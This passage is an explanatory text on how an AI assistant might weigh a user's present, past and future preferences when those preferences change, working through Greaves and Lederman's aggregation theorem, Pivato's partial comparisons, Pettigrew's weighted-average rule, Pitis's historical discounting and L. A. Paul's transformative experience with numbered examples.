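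Suppose Paul was an artist for 30 years and has been a banker for ten, so the artist's preferences get a weight of 3/4 and the banker's get 1/4. The artist rates the life of a successful banker at 0.3 and the banker rates it at 1, so it scores 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475. The artist rates the life of a struggling artist at 0.8, so it scores at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, even if the banker gives it 0. If evening classes in art appreciation would lead Paul back to that life, the assistant should therefore enrol him, although he sees no value in them.

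Now suppose that Paul is still an artist. If he goes to business school, he expects to have an artist's tastes for ten more years and then a banker's for 30. With the weights reversed, the banker's life scores 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. If he stays an artist, only his artist's preferences count, and that life scores 0.8. By this measure, the assistant should help Paul become a banker, even though he doesn't now want to be one.

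Adding the two selves' ratings, or comparing the artist's 0.8 with the banker's 1, assumes the zero-one rule, which counts every self's best possibility the same. The banker's 1 only means that he would prefer no other life. If his best life were worth 0.7 on the artist's scale, becoming a banker would be a loss even when each life is scored by the preferences held in it. The drop from 0.8 to 0.3 doesn't depend on this rule, because both numbers come from the artist's own preferences among gambles. That makes present preferences easier to apply, but it is no reason to base the choice on them.

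Greaves and Lederman think any theory that measures well-being by satisfied preferences faces the same difficulty. Judging a whole life from one moment in it seems unappealing to them, as do the other proposals they know of.

### Combining the two rankings

The assistant might still hope for a rule that takes the artist's and the banker's extended preferences and produces one ranking. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show how little such a rule can do under some natural conditions. Their result is a relative of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns the combination of several people's rankings into one. They state it for different people, but it also applies to selves. The conditions are roughly these:

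- If every self prefers one life to another, the combined ranking puts that life higher.
- If one life is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.
- The rule treats the selves alike. It may give the artist extra say about an artist's life, but then it has to give the banker the same extra say about a banker's life.
- How the combined ranking orders two lives depends only on how the selves order those two. This condition is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
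- The rule works for a wide range of preferences that the selves might have.

Arrow also required the combined ranking to cover every pair. Greaves and Lederman drop that requirement, since some lives may be incomparable. Even so, they prove that every self has a veto. If either the artist or the banker prefers one life to another, the rule can never rank the other one higher.

With two selves, the reason is fairly easy to see. Suppose the rule ranks life $x$ above life $y$ whenever the artist prefers $x$ and the banker prefers $y$. Take a case in which their full rankings, from best to worst, are

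$$\text{artist: } x,\ y,\ z \qquad\qquad \text{banker: } y,\ z,\ x$$

The rule ranks $x$ above $y$ by assumption, and $y$ above $z$ because both selves agree about that. So it must rank $x$ above $z$, although only the artist prefers $x$ to $z$. By independence, it must do the same whenever the artist prefers $x$ to $z$ and the banker prefers $z$ to $x$, wherever they place $y$. Repeating this argument for other options shows that if the artist wins one dispute, he wins all of them. Because the rule treats the two selves alike, the banker would also have to win all of them. They can't both win the same dispute, so neither can win any.

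The numbers from Paul's gambles don't help. The zero and unit of each self's utility scale are arbitrary, so when only two lives are compared, 0.8 and 0.3 can be replaced by any other two numbers in the same order. Greaves and Lederman use a result of Amartya Sen's to show that, under independence, a rule based on such utilities can do no more than a rule based on rankings alone.

An assistant with many users needs a rule before it knows what they want, so it isn't enough for a designer to reply that the rule only has to work for Paul. Greaves and Lederman add that even if each case had its own rule, combining those rules would give one general rule, and the theorem would apply to that.

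They advise giving up independence. The best-known rule without it is the Borda rule, which gives each life points for its place in each self's ranking. Suppose that the banker would most like to be a successful banker, then a successful artist, then a struggling artist, all with tastes to match:

| Life | Artist's points | Banker's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful artist, artist's tastes | 4 | 3 | 7 |
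| Successful banker, banker's tastes | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Struggling artist, artist's tastes | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Struggling artist, banker's tastes | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Paul can't become a successful artist, so the assistant should recommend business school by 6 points to 5. The recommendation changes if we add two more lives, those of a struggling poet and a struggling musician with tastes to match. The struggling artist ranks both just below his own life and above banking. The banker ranks both just below the struggling artist's life. The struggling artist now gets 5 + 4 = 9 points and the successful banker 2 + 6 = 8, so the assistant should recommend art school, even though Paul was never going to be a poet or a musician.

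Greaves and Lederman object to the Borda rule for a different reason. If a life's place in a ranking is enough to compare people, we could use places in their ordinary rankings and never ask who they would rather be. They see more promise in something like the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking that reverses the fewest of the judges' pairwise preferences. This may work for a large population, but it can't settle a dispute between two selves with an equal say. Any ranking without ties reverses one self's preference on each pair of lives they disagree about, so all such rankings that respect the points of agreement do equally well. If one self counts for slightly more, the rule picks that self's ranking.

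They propose the rule only as a starting point, and suggest looking for a version that uses the strength of preferences as well as their order. A theorem of Harsanyi's limits such a version. If each self's preferences and the combined preferences all fit expected utility theory, and the combined preferences follow any preference the selves share, including preferences between gambles, then the combined utility is a weighted sum of the selves' utilities. An assistant with weights and a common scale could compare any two lives. Without them, it could use only the points on which the artist and the banker agree.

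The case for dropping independence is also weaker for an assistant than for a theory of well-being. Voting theorists defend independence partly because people can manipulate rules that violate it. Greaves and Lederman reply that nobody votes on facts about well-being. But an assistant relies on what people tell it, so Paul could skew a Borda count by claiming to rank banking last.

### Accepting only some comparisons

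The assistant could instead accept that it can't rank some pairs of lives. It could still rank others. Both Pauls rank being a struggling artist with a banker's tastes last, so the assistant should avoid anything that would give Paul a banker's tastes without a banker's career. If the banker would also rather be a successful artist than a struggling one, the assistant should help Paul sell his paintings. But it can't recommend one school over the other, and in practice this favors the artist's life, since Paul will remain an artist if the assistant does nothing.

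In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) develops a more informative version of this idea by ranking psychophysical states, each of which pairs a mind with a set of physical circumstances. The ranking can leave pairs of states unranked as long as it meets two conditions. For any one mind, it must agree with that mind's own ranking of circumstances. For any two people, there must be circumstances good enough to make the second clearly better off than the first, and others bad enough to make her clearly worse off.

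He argues that we should compare how well off a person actually is before a change with how well off she would be after it, rather than let her preferences from either time decide. He thinks we can sometimes do this because people already do it when they remember whether they enjoyed the piano more as teenagers, or save money because they expect to need it more later.

Comparisons get harder as the minds become less alike. In one of Pivato's examples, everyone's well-being has the same unit, but we don't know exactly where each person's zero is. The possible error grows with the psychological distance $d$ between two people. Someone with well-being $r_2$ on her own scale is then definitely better off than someone with $r_1$ on his only if

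$$r_1 + c\,d < r_2$$

where $c$ says how fast the uncertainty grows. Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is 1, and that the artist and the banker are 0.5 apart. Starting from 0.8, Paul would need more than 1.3 as a banker before the assistant could call the change an improvement. A score of 1 leaves the two lives unranked. If he only came to enjoy commercial illustration, a change of 0.05, anything above 0.85 would count as an improvement.

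Splitting the change into small steps doesn't avoid this. If Paul moved towards banking in ten steps of 0.05 and gained 0.02 with each, no gain would exceed the margin for its step. The formula also needs a common unit and a measure of psychological distance, and nobody knows how to measure the distance between an artist and a banker.

Pivato also considers building large comparisons out of small ones without such a formula, an idea he generalises from Ignacio Ortuño-Ortin and John Roemer. Each person compares only minds similar to her own, and we link these comparisons into chains. An artist can judge what it is like to be a designer, a designer can judge what it is like to be an advertising executive, and so on until we reach the banker. If each step is an improvement, so is the whole change, even if the artist disagrees. On this view, the artist's 0.3 is ignored because he is too unlike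 the banker to judge.

But chains of comparisons can lead to contradictions. Suppose that Paul's mind could change from artist to designer to executive to banker and back to artist, and that at each step it would be worth paying £1,000 to move on. If he starts with £9,000, he ends up as the same artist with £5,000, yet the chain implies that he is better off. Pivato proves that this can't happen if the space of possible minds has no holes and the local comparisons fit together consistently. A learner would have to check both conditions.

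A gap in such a ranking can mean either that we don't know how two selves compare or that there is no fact about how they compare. Pivato explains the difference with an analogy from physics. If two distant events happen at nearly the same time, we may be unable to measure which came first, although one of them did. But according to special relativity, some pairs of events have no order in time. If the gap between artist and banker is of the first kind, the assistant can look for better evidence, for instance from people who have made the same change. If it is of the second kind, no evidence will help.

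### When agreement fails too

One might think that the assistant can at least trust a comparison on which both of the selves involved agree. Bykvist shows that this can produce a circle. Suppose Paul could also become a teacher, and that each possible self would rank the three lives as follows, from best to worst:

- The artist prefers teaching, then art, then banking.
- The banker prefers art, then banking, then teaching.
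- The teacher prefers banking, then teaching, then art.

The artist and the banker agree that art is better than banking, the banker and the teacher that banking is better than teaching, and the teacher and the artist that teaching is better than art. Each self's ranking is consistent, but an assistant that follows the majority would end up with a cycle. Requiring all three selves to agree removes the cycle, but then the assistant can't rank any two of the careers. Pivato notes that even requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't rule out cycles, and here each comparison has exactly two supporters out of three.

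Unanimity can also conflict with how the lives would feel to the person leading them. In another of Bykvist's cases, a person would prefer the first of two lives whichever one she led. If she led the first, she would give it 0 and the second −2. If she led the second, she would give the first 8 and the second 6. Positive numbers again mean that she favours a life, negative numbers that she disfavours it, and 0 that she is neutral. She would therefore feel nothing about the first life if she led it, but would be glad to be leading the second. Bykvist concludes that her preferences between the two lives don't determine which is better for her.

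Anyone who finds that hard to accept can keep the shared preference and give up the principle that a life is good for someone exactly when she would favour it while leading it. Either way, an assistant that relies on unanimity has taken a side. Standard gambles wouldn't reveal the problem, because their zero point is arbitrary and doesn't separate lives a person favours from lives she is indifferent to.

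### Using a list of goods

Voorhoeve's more radical conclusion is that if no measure of preference satisfaction can respect both Pauls, perhaps we should measure how well a life goes in some other way. Following the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, he suggests a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important. It includes health, leisure and wealth, and broader items such as developing one's abilities, enjoying one's job and succeeding in one's main projects. Because of cases like Paul's, he adds the conditions that enable people to keep or develop the tastes they want to have.

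The usual objection is that one list with one set of weights doesn't respect each person's own view of her life. Voorhoeve replies that this objection depends on the assumption that some other measure does, and that no measure of preference satisfaction can do so fully once extended preferences change. This is a fair reply to someone who favours a preference-satisfaction measure, but it doesn't show that the list comes close enough to what either Paul wants.

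Philosophers also disagree about why items belong on the list. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) observed that we seem to use objective standards when we judge how urgent people's claims are, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. In *Utilities, preferences, and substantive goods*, Harsanyi (1996) held that things are good for us ultimately because they satisfy our needs and interests. He thought people's basic desires are much the same, although their preferences often differ greatly. That would explain why both Pauls want to be healthy, and why a list of what they share is little help in choosing between art and banking.

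The list works best when one option is at least as good on every item and better on some. If two business schools lead to the same career and one would leave Paul healthier and with more free time, the assistant can recommend that one without deciding whether his present or future self is right. It can also protect his health and savings while he makes up his mind.

Even this modest use of the list can contradict what the selves want. Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, found a conflict between preferring whatever is better on every item and showing even minimal respect for people's different evaluations. Pivato gives a simple example, which we can adapt to Paul. Suppose that the list has only two items, wealth and creative work. Life $x$ has 1 unit of wealth and 2 of creative work, and life $y$ has 2 of wealth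 and 1 of creative work. The artist prefers $x$ and the banker prefers $y$, and an extra 0.01 of each good wouldn't change either preference. Then:

- Life $x$ with 0.01 more of each good and a banker's tastes is better than $x$ with an artist's tastes, because it has more of everything on the list.
- Life $y$ with a banker's tastes is better still, because the banker prefers it.
- Life $y$ with 0.01 more of each good and an artist's tastes is better than that, because it has more of everything.
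- Life $x$ with an artist's tastes is better again, because the artist prefers it. But this is where we started.

The assistant could avoid the circle by using the list only to compare lives with the same tastes. But then it couldn't use the list to judge changes of taste, which was the list's purpose. Alternatively, it could use the list to override each self's own trade-offs between the goods. But then it might tell the artist that he is wrong to accept less money for more time to paint, even if his tastes were never going to change.

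Overruling the selves also requires weighting the items, since neither of Paul's options is better on all of them. Banking would bring him more money, while art school would let him keep the tastes he wants to have. According to Pivato, Arrow saw in 1973 that combining such items into a single index raises much the same problem as comparing people's well-being, because it is unclear why one index should apply to people with very different goals. The designer of Paul's assistant would have to decide how much money makes up for losing a love of art, and the artist and the banker would give different answers.

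## Setting the weights and combining the preferences

Once the assistant has put all of a person's selves on a common scale, it still has to decide how much each one counts. We can test different weights on Aneri's choice of career, with the same numbers as before. Police work is worth 3 to her now and would be worth 10 to her as an officer. Conservation, which wouldn't change her values, is worth 5.

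### Pettigrew's rule

Pettigrew combines the selves' utilities but not their beliefs. For beliefs he uses only the present self's, since she can already treat what her other selves think as evidence. For utilities, he takes a weighted average over the selves who exist in each possible future:

$$V(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a) \sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(a, s)$$

A state $s$ describes both what happens in the world and how the person's values develop. $U_{s,i}$ is her utility function at time $i$ in that state, and the weights $\alpha_{s,i}$ add up to 1 within each state.

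Aneri the officer has weight $w$. If Aneri is sure that the job would change her, she should join the police when $w$ is above 2/7 (about 0.29), as before. If she thinks there is only a 60% chance that it would, the score for police work falls from $3 + 7w$ to $3 + 4.2w$, and $w$ has to be above about 0.48.

The rule needs detailed outcomes, because a self's utility for a vague outcome depends on that self's beliefs about how it will turn out. Suppose the officer would value a city posting at 20 and a rural one at 0, and would be too optimistic, putting the chance of a city posting at 50%. Police work is then worth 10 to her. If present Aneri puts the chance at 25%, the rule should use 5 for the officer instead. Pettigrew therefore applies the rule to outcomes that settle everything any of the selves will ever care about, which is a lot for a learner to list.

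### Why take an average

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that the combined utilities shouldn't be further from every self's utilities than they have to be. We can plot each of Aneri's selves as a point on a graph, with her utility for police work on one axis and for conservation on the other. Present Aneri is at (3, 5), and Aneri as an officer would be at (10, 1). The weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them, and for any point off that line, some point on it is closer to both selves.

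For example, a cautious rule might give each job the lower of its two utilities. The combined utilities would then be (3, 1), which is 4 from present Aneri's and 7 from the officer's. The weighted average, about (4.7, 4.0), is closer to both, at 2.0 from present Aneri's and 6.1 from the officer's.

These are straight-line distances. If we instead add up the differences for each job, the cautious point is still 4 from one self and 7 from the other, but the two selves are 11 apart. Any point closer to one self than the cautious point is must be further from the other, so the argument no longer excludes the cautious rule.

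Pettigrew derives straight-line distance from five conditions, and adding up differences violates only the fifth. Under that condition, if two people rank a pair of options the same way and one of them swaps her utilities for those options, the distance between the two people must grow by an amount that depends only on how far apart each person rates the options. Reversing a ranking should plausibly increase the distance, but it is harder to see why the increase must be exactly the same whenever those gaps are the same, unless we already want straight-line distance.

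Harsanyi's theorem, which came up in Paul's case, gives firmer support for using a weighted sum. Suppose one option is worth 3 to both the present self and the later one. The other is a coin flip between an outcome worth 10 to the present self and 0 to the later self, and an outcome with those values reversed. Each self expects 5 from the coin flip, so both prefer it. The cautious rule scores both outcomes of the flip at 0, so it picks the sure option. A weighted sum never overrides a preference that both selves share.

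Averaging also avoids the vetoes that blocked any ranking of Paul's lives. If the preferences share a common scale and the weights are fixed in advance, averaging satisfies versions of the conditions that produced those vetoes. But none of these arguments establishes what the weights should be.

### Equal weights

Suppose Aneri has had her present values for ten years, and would spend 40 years as an officer. Her past self rated both jobs as she does now. The main candidates give these results:

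| Weighting | Officer's weight | Police score (conservation scores 5) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for past, present and later self | 0.33 | 5.33 | Police |
| Equal for each year | 0.80 | 8.60 | Police |
| Everything to the present self | 0 | 3 | Conservation |
| Everything to the later self | 1 | 10 | Police |
| Officer counts half as much as the present self | 0.33 | 5.33 | Police |
| The same, but the past self also counts half | 0.25 | 4.75 | Conservation |

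Giving each self equal weight sounds fair, but the result depends on how we count selves. If we divide Aneri's police career into two selves, the career's total weight rises from a third to a half. Weighting each self by the number of years it lasts avoids this, but then the officer gets 80% of the weight.

Pettigrew thinks that requiring equal weights would alienate people from their own decisions. Aneri would have to give as much consideration to her present self as to her self in 50 years, with whom she may share few memories or values. Philosophers have made a similar complaint about utilitarianism. Utilitarians can reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view, but Pettigrew sees no reason why a theory of personal decisions should.

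Giving each self equal weight can also favor giving in to one's surroundings. Imagine someone in an oppressive society who could campaign for modest reforms. Her past, present and later selves would each rate that future 5. If she instead learned to approve of the oppression, her past and present selves would rate that future 2 and her later self would rate it 12. The second future has the higher average, 5.33 against 5, so under equal weights she should learn to approve. Pettigrew says we could give no weight to a self with intolerable values, but that wouldn't help with milder cases, in which someone sells out.

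There is still a formal case for equal weights. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, require the combined preferences to satisfy expected utility theory, respect unanimity and not depend on whose preferences are whose. They also limit how much the available options, or preferences about unavailable ones, can affect the result. The only rules that meet all these conditions are versions of the zero-one rule with equal weights.

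Peitler and Schlag apply this to one person's selves, with one self for each period. Suppose each self halves the value of a pleasure for every day of delay and doesn't care about past pleasures. If the person has a fixed amount of pleasure to spread over three days, each unit counts 1 on the first day, 1.5 on the second and 1.75 on the third, because earlier selves value later pleasures but later selves don't value earlier ones. So if all her selves count equally, she should save everything for the last day. Peitler and Schlag acknowledge that this follows from the assumption that nobody cares about her own past, and they leave open whether that is plausible. Someone who enjoys having had a good holiday would give more weight to the earlier days.

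### Giving one self all the weight

If only the present self counts, Aneri should choose conservation. Peitler and Schlag show that this approach can ignore a later self's preference even when following it would leave the present self no worse off. Suppose today's self values tomorrow's pleasure half as much as today's, so she is indifferent between 10 units of pleasure today and 5 today plus 10 tomorrow. Tomorrow's self prefers the second plan and nobody else objects, but the plans tie if only today's utility counts. This is a good argument against giving later selves zero weight, but any positive weight, however small, would break the tie.

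A better defence is the sceptic's point that present utilities already include concern for later selves. If Carroll and colleagues are right to doubt that the weights can be cleanly separated from those utilities, averaging may count the same concern twice. Suppose one of the three points that Aneri gives police work comes from her wish for the officer to be happy. With a weight of 0.3 for the officer, police work scores $0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.1$, which beats conservation. Without that point, it scores 4.4 and loses. A learner that infers utilities from Aneri's choices can't easily tell whether to count the point.

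People who give all the weight to their later self often reason, "I'll be glad I did it." This can be sensible when deciding whether to go for a run, but Pettigrew uses the case of Deborah to show how it goes wrong. She wants a baby and has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk will be gone in three months, and she much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, since waiting would have produced a different child.

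Suppose Deborah now assigns a utility of 2 to conceiving immediately and 8 to waiting, and would later assign 10 to having had whichever child she had. Her later selves favour neither option, so any positive weight on her present preference gives waiting the higher combined utility. The argument from later gladness leaves out that present preference.

This verdict depends on the two later utilities being equal. If caring for a sick child would deepen the bond, so that Deborah would later assign that life a utility of 14, then under the rule she should conceive now if her later self had more than 60% of the weight. Pettigrew could reply that this later self's values are further from Deborah's present ones and so deserve less weight. But most people's objection to conceiving now concerns the child's illness and doesn't seem to depend on how strongly Deborah would bond with the child.

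Pettigrew argues that this reasoning makes a second mistake by considering whether your later self would prefer an alternative she didn't get. Suppose one pill would make you love lemon sorbet (8) and love chocolate ice cream slightly more (9), and it comes with lemon sorbet. Another would make you hate lemon sorbet (−9) and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less (−8), and it comes with chocolate ice cream. After the first pill you would wish you had the chocolate, and after the second you would be glad you had it. The first pill is still obviously better, because you would get something you loved. The useful comparison is between how much each later self would value what she got, 8 against −8.

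### Weights that fall with psychological distance

Pettigrew's own suggestions draw on Derek Parfit. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These connections come in degrees. Parfit compares a person to a nation, whose history we can divide into successive nations when enough has changed. If Aneri is only weakly connected to the officer, she can reasonably care less about what the officer wants. Joining the police comes out ahead only if the officer's preferences get more than 40% of the weight given to her present ones.

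Parfit's best-known example is a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking it. Parfit thinks she may reasonably feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her husband can't release her from it because he is only that man's later self.

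This looks like Alice's request that her assistant refuse her future orders for fast food. But Parfit contrasts the nobleman with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can refuse without believing in successive selves, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. Alice seems closer to the smoker when she craves a burger. If so, the assistant has a reason to refuse her that doesn't depend on how much weight her later self deserves.

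Pettigrew also lets a self's weight fall as its values move away from the present self's, counting only the values relevant to the decision. His example is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit 10% of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do this now but knows he will regret it when he retires. If his retired self had a fixed weight, a strong enough objection from that self would always decide the matter. Pettigrew says that if the weight instead falls as the retired self's wishes become more extreme, the lower weight balances the stronger wishes and Fernando should commit.

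Whether they balance depends on how fast the weight falls. Suppose present Fernando values committing 4 more than not committing, and retired Fernando values it $G$ less. If the retired self's weight relative to the present self's is $1/G$, his objection always counts for 1, so it never outweighs the present self's 4. If the relative weight is $1/\sqrt{G}$, his objection counts for $\sqrt{G}$, which exceeds 4 once $G$ is above 16. Pettigrew doesn't specify a rate. It is also worrying that, if an assistant followed this proposal, a later self who would be miserable may lose influence because she would mind so much.

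Burri (2022), in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reverses the example. Fernanda currently wants to spend 10% of her pension on quirky portraits, but in retirement she will want to give it to charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to Fernanda's later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but only because it puts so few constraints on the weights. For the same reason, she thinks the theory gives limited practical guidance. A designer who followed her suggestion would have to decide which of a user's values are morally better.

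In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) denies that a self's place in time affects its moral worth. The present self has more power only because she comes first. Viganò gives the future self a "right to an open present" rather than a weight. This right obliges the present self to protect what anyone would need to pursue their own values, such as health, education and income. For example, a young athlete may train for a professional career, but she should also get an education in case she later wants something else.

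An assistant could follow this rule without measuring how strongly anyone wants anything. But it couldn't use the rule to choose between police work and conservation if both would leave Aneri healthy, solvent and free to change careers.

### What past selves are owed

Many philosophers give past selves no weight. Pettigrew quotes Richard Brandt, who thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Krister Bykvist's similar "harmony view", as Viganò summarises it, holds that a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences support it, so it can't outweigh them.

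Parfit and James Griffin described a lifelong atheist who, frightened on his deathbed, wants a priest. If it seems wrong to call one, perhaps his past values count. Pettigrew is unconvinced because he thinks the man is probably still an atheist at heart and is only tempted. If someone had converted sincerely a week before a fatal accident, we would see nothing wrong with her asking for a priest.

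Pettigrew's own argument for giving weight to past preferences rests on sacrifice. In one example, Roshni's grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and hoped that she would go to university. Even after her grandmother's death, it seems reasonable for Roshni to let this affect whether she goes. Pettigrew goes further, arguing that someone who has justly benefited from certain sacrifices is obliged to give some weight to what the person who made them wanted. He applies the same principle to a person's past selves. Blandine used to long to play in a band but now wants to study physics. If her younger self stayed in to study so that she would have a choice, she is obliged to give that self's musical ambitions some weight.

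The obligation is stronger when the earlier self sacrificed more, and there is none if that self expected to be repaid. This exception is hard to apply because the assistant would need to know the person's motives as well as her actions. If Alice ate salad for a year so that she would be healthy later, her later self has benefited. But if she did it because she expected to enjoy being healthy, she may not have made the kind of sacrifice that creates an obligation.

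### Plans that a later self undoes

If Aneri always gives most weight to whichever self is present, her weights will shift as time passes. Suppose that as a new recruit she would pay £50 to swap a closely supervised posting for an independent one. Once the job has changed her values, she would pay £50 to swap back. She ends up in the posting she started with, £100 poorer.

Arif Ahmed used this kind of loss to argue that Parfit's discounting is irrational. Connections to our future selves fade quickly at first and then slowly. We will lose many of our current short-term memories within the next hour, but an extra hour a year from now will remove hardly any more. If our concern follows these connections, we will discount an hour's delay heavily when it is close and barely at all when it is far away. This is the pattern that made Alice resolve to skip the burger and then order it. Ahmed argues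 that a rational person's discounting should look the same from any date, and that if it does, only a constant rate avoids exposure to a sure loss.

Pettigrew replies that a person needn't discount the future in the same way every day. The day someone's child is born stays with her for longer than an ordinary Tuesday, so on that day she is more closely connected to tomorrow's self. He admits that a run of ordinary days would still expose her to losses, but denies that this makes her irrational, because no other preferences would do better in every decision she might face. If Aneri had wanted the supervised posting all along, she would have avoided the double payment. But if she could choose only once, that preference would have given her the posting she didn't want. We can use a person's fixed utilities to measure the damage from inconsistent beliefs, but we have no fixed standard when the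 utilities themselves change.

This is a reasonable defence of Aneri's character, but an assistant shouldn't rely on it. Pettigrew also says she has no reason to expect the exact pair of offers that would exploit her. But an assistant that makes thousands of purchases for someone might well be offered such pairs, and sellers could learn to create them.

Planning ahead would help. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes how economists model a present-biased person as a series of selves playing a game. A "sophisticated" self correctly predicts what later selves will do and chooses her best response. An assistant that reasoned this way would decline the first £50 swap because it would foresee the second. But it would also have to give up any plan that a later self would abandon, even if the plan was best by Aneri's present weights.

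### Combining different discount rates

Even when nobody's values change, adding up preferences can produce plans that fall apart. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who cares about both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and she halves its value for each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and she multiplies its value by 0.9 for each day of delay. Her plans then have these values:

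- If she always plays, the total is 1.00.
- If she always works, the total is 3.00.
- If she plays today and works from tomorrow, the total is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.20$.
- If she plays for two days and then works, the total is 3.18.

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, she faces the same numbers and makes the same plan again. She ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four.

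Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose each party's preferences satisfy expected utility theory and stay consistent over time, and we want the combined preferences to do the same. We also want the combined preferences to be indifferent between two options whenever every party is, and to give every party some influence. If the parties may have different discount rates, no rule can meet all these conditions with rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, because the combined preferences would need a discount rate equal to each party's own. The difficulty disappears if the parties' rates are the same.

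The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, Pitis multiplies each party's weight by that party's discount factor. After one day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Starting work at that point scores $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, and playing for another day first scores $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so she starts work as planned. A learner only has to store one extra number for each objective, but a standard reinforcement learner, whose reward depends only on the present situation, can't represent these changing weights without them.

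The method keeps the plan consistent by letting the first day's preferences govern all later ones, which is a bad result if the person changes. Pitis therefore proposes "historical discounting", in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades. A parameter $\eta$ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly this happens. In his test, a person who starts out wanting to play every day comes, over ten steps, to want to play only occasionally:

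| $\eta$ | Best plan | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With $\eta$ at 0.98, the later selves eventually get their occasional play, and the first self loses almost nothing because she discounts the distant future so heavily. She would lose more if she cared a lot about it, as the Russian socialist did. Pitis also stresses that comparing values across different histories requires a further choice about the combined discount rate, which he regards as an ethical question and leaves open.

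### Whether a person is a group

All these methods treat a person's present and future selves as if they were members of a group. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that this ignores what the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and Marya Schechtman describe as the practical unity that makes someone a person instead of a collection of moments of consciousness. This idea is appealing partly because most of what people care about takes years. When Chinara starts her novel, she needs her later selves to finish it, so it would be odd for her to think of them as other parties whose interests she has to balance against her own.

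On this view, when Alice decides to eat better, she is trying to become someone who eats well. An assistant that gives 30% of the weight to the preferences of a later Alice who loves burgers takes her failure as given and compromises with it. *Constructive Alignment* surveys research that gives this view some support, since repeated actions can stabilise a person's commitments and limit her later choices.

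Pettigrew doesn't deny that a person is a unity. He compares her to a university, which lasts for centuries and is also made up of the people who belong to it at different times. Each self is like the university's chief executive, who decides on behalf of the whole while she is in office. Unlike Alice's selves, though, a university's members also have lives outside it.

The objection is strongest for commitments that a person still holds. It is less useful to an assistant when the person no longer holds the commitment, as with the middle-aged nobleman, because then the two selves disagree about what the unified person is trying to do. One could say that the person should settle this, and Pettigrew also expects people to set their own weights after reflection. An assistant could ask Alice to set hers, but the weights she chooses may change along with her other preferences.

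## How well future preferences can be predicted

One of Aneri's career scores was a 10 for how much she would value police work once she was an officer. Nobody can observe that score while she is still deciding, so the assistant has to estimate it from her forecast, people who have already made the same choice, or a model of her.

### Experiences that people can't value in advance

In "Becoming a Vampire," the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it, but they say you can't know what it's like until you become one. If they're right, you can't choose by comparing what the two lives would be like for you. Your friends' advice is also suspect, because they now have vampires' preferences.

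Durian is a fruit that some people find repulsive and others adore. Someone who has never tasted it can't choose between durian and pineapple by asking which taste she prefers, but the stakes are low enough that she could flip a coin. The stakes are much higher for a deaf person considering a cochlear implant, or for someone deciding whether to have a first child. L. A. Paul argues that these experiences teach people things they can't learn in any other way, and also change what they care about.

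Pettigrew restates the problem in terms of expected utility. To decide whether to apply to adopt a child, he needs to know his utility for being a parent. That depends partly on what the bond with a child feels like, which he can't know yet. The problem affects present utilities as well as later ones. If police work is unlike anything Aneri has done, she may not know that it is worth 3 to her now. A standard gamble won't help, because she would have to say which gamble is exactly as good as an outcome she can't evaluate.

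The argument is weaker against an assistant than against a person deliberating alone, since the assistant may have evidence the person lacks. But L. A. Paul sometimes suggests that the utility of an experience isn't defined before the person has it, in which case no evidence could reveal it. Pettigrew replies that Paul's examples show only that people don't know their utilities. If utility measured pleasure, for instance, it could be a definite amount that nobody can know in advance.

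L. A. Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. Pettigrew objects that this ignores everything about the outcome except the value of discovery. He sees no more reason to do that than to choose by moral or aesthetic value alone.

### Learning from people who have done it

Pettigrew's solution is to treat the unknown utility like any other uncertain fact. Suppose that, on his scale, 30% of parents value parenthood at −12, 60% at 3 and 10% at 10. If he uses these shares as his own probabilities, the expected utility of becoming a parent is

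$$0.3 \times (-12) + 0.6 \times 3 + 0.1 \times 10 = -0.8$$

If staying child-free is worth 0 to him, he shouldn't apply. (The calculation assumes that he can put other parents' feelings on his own scale, which is the problem Isaacs raised.)

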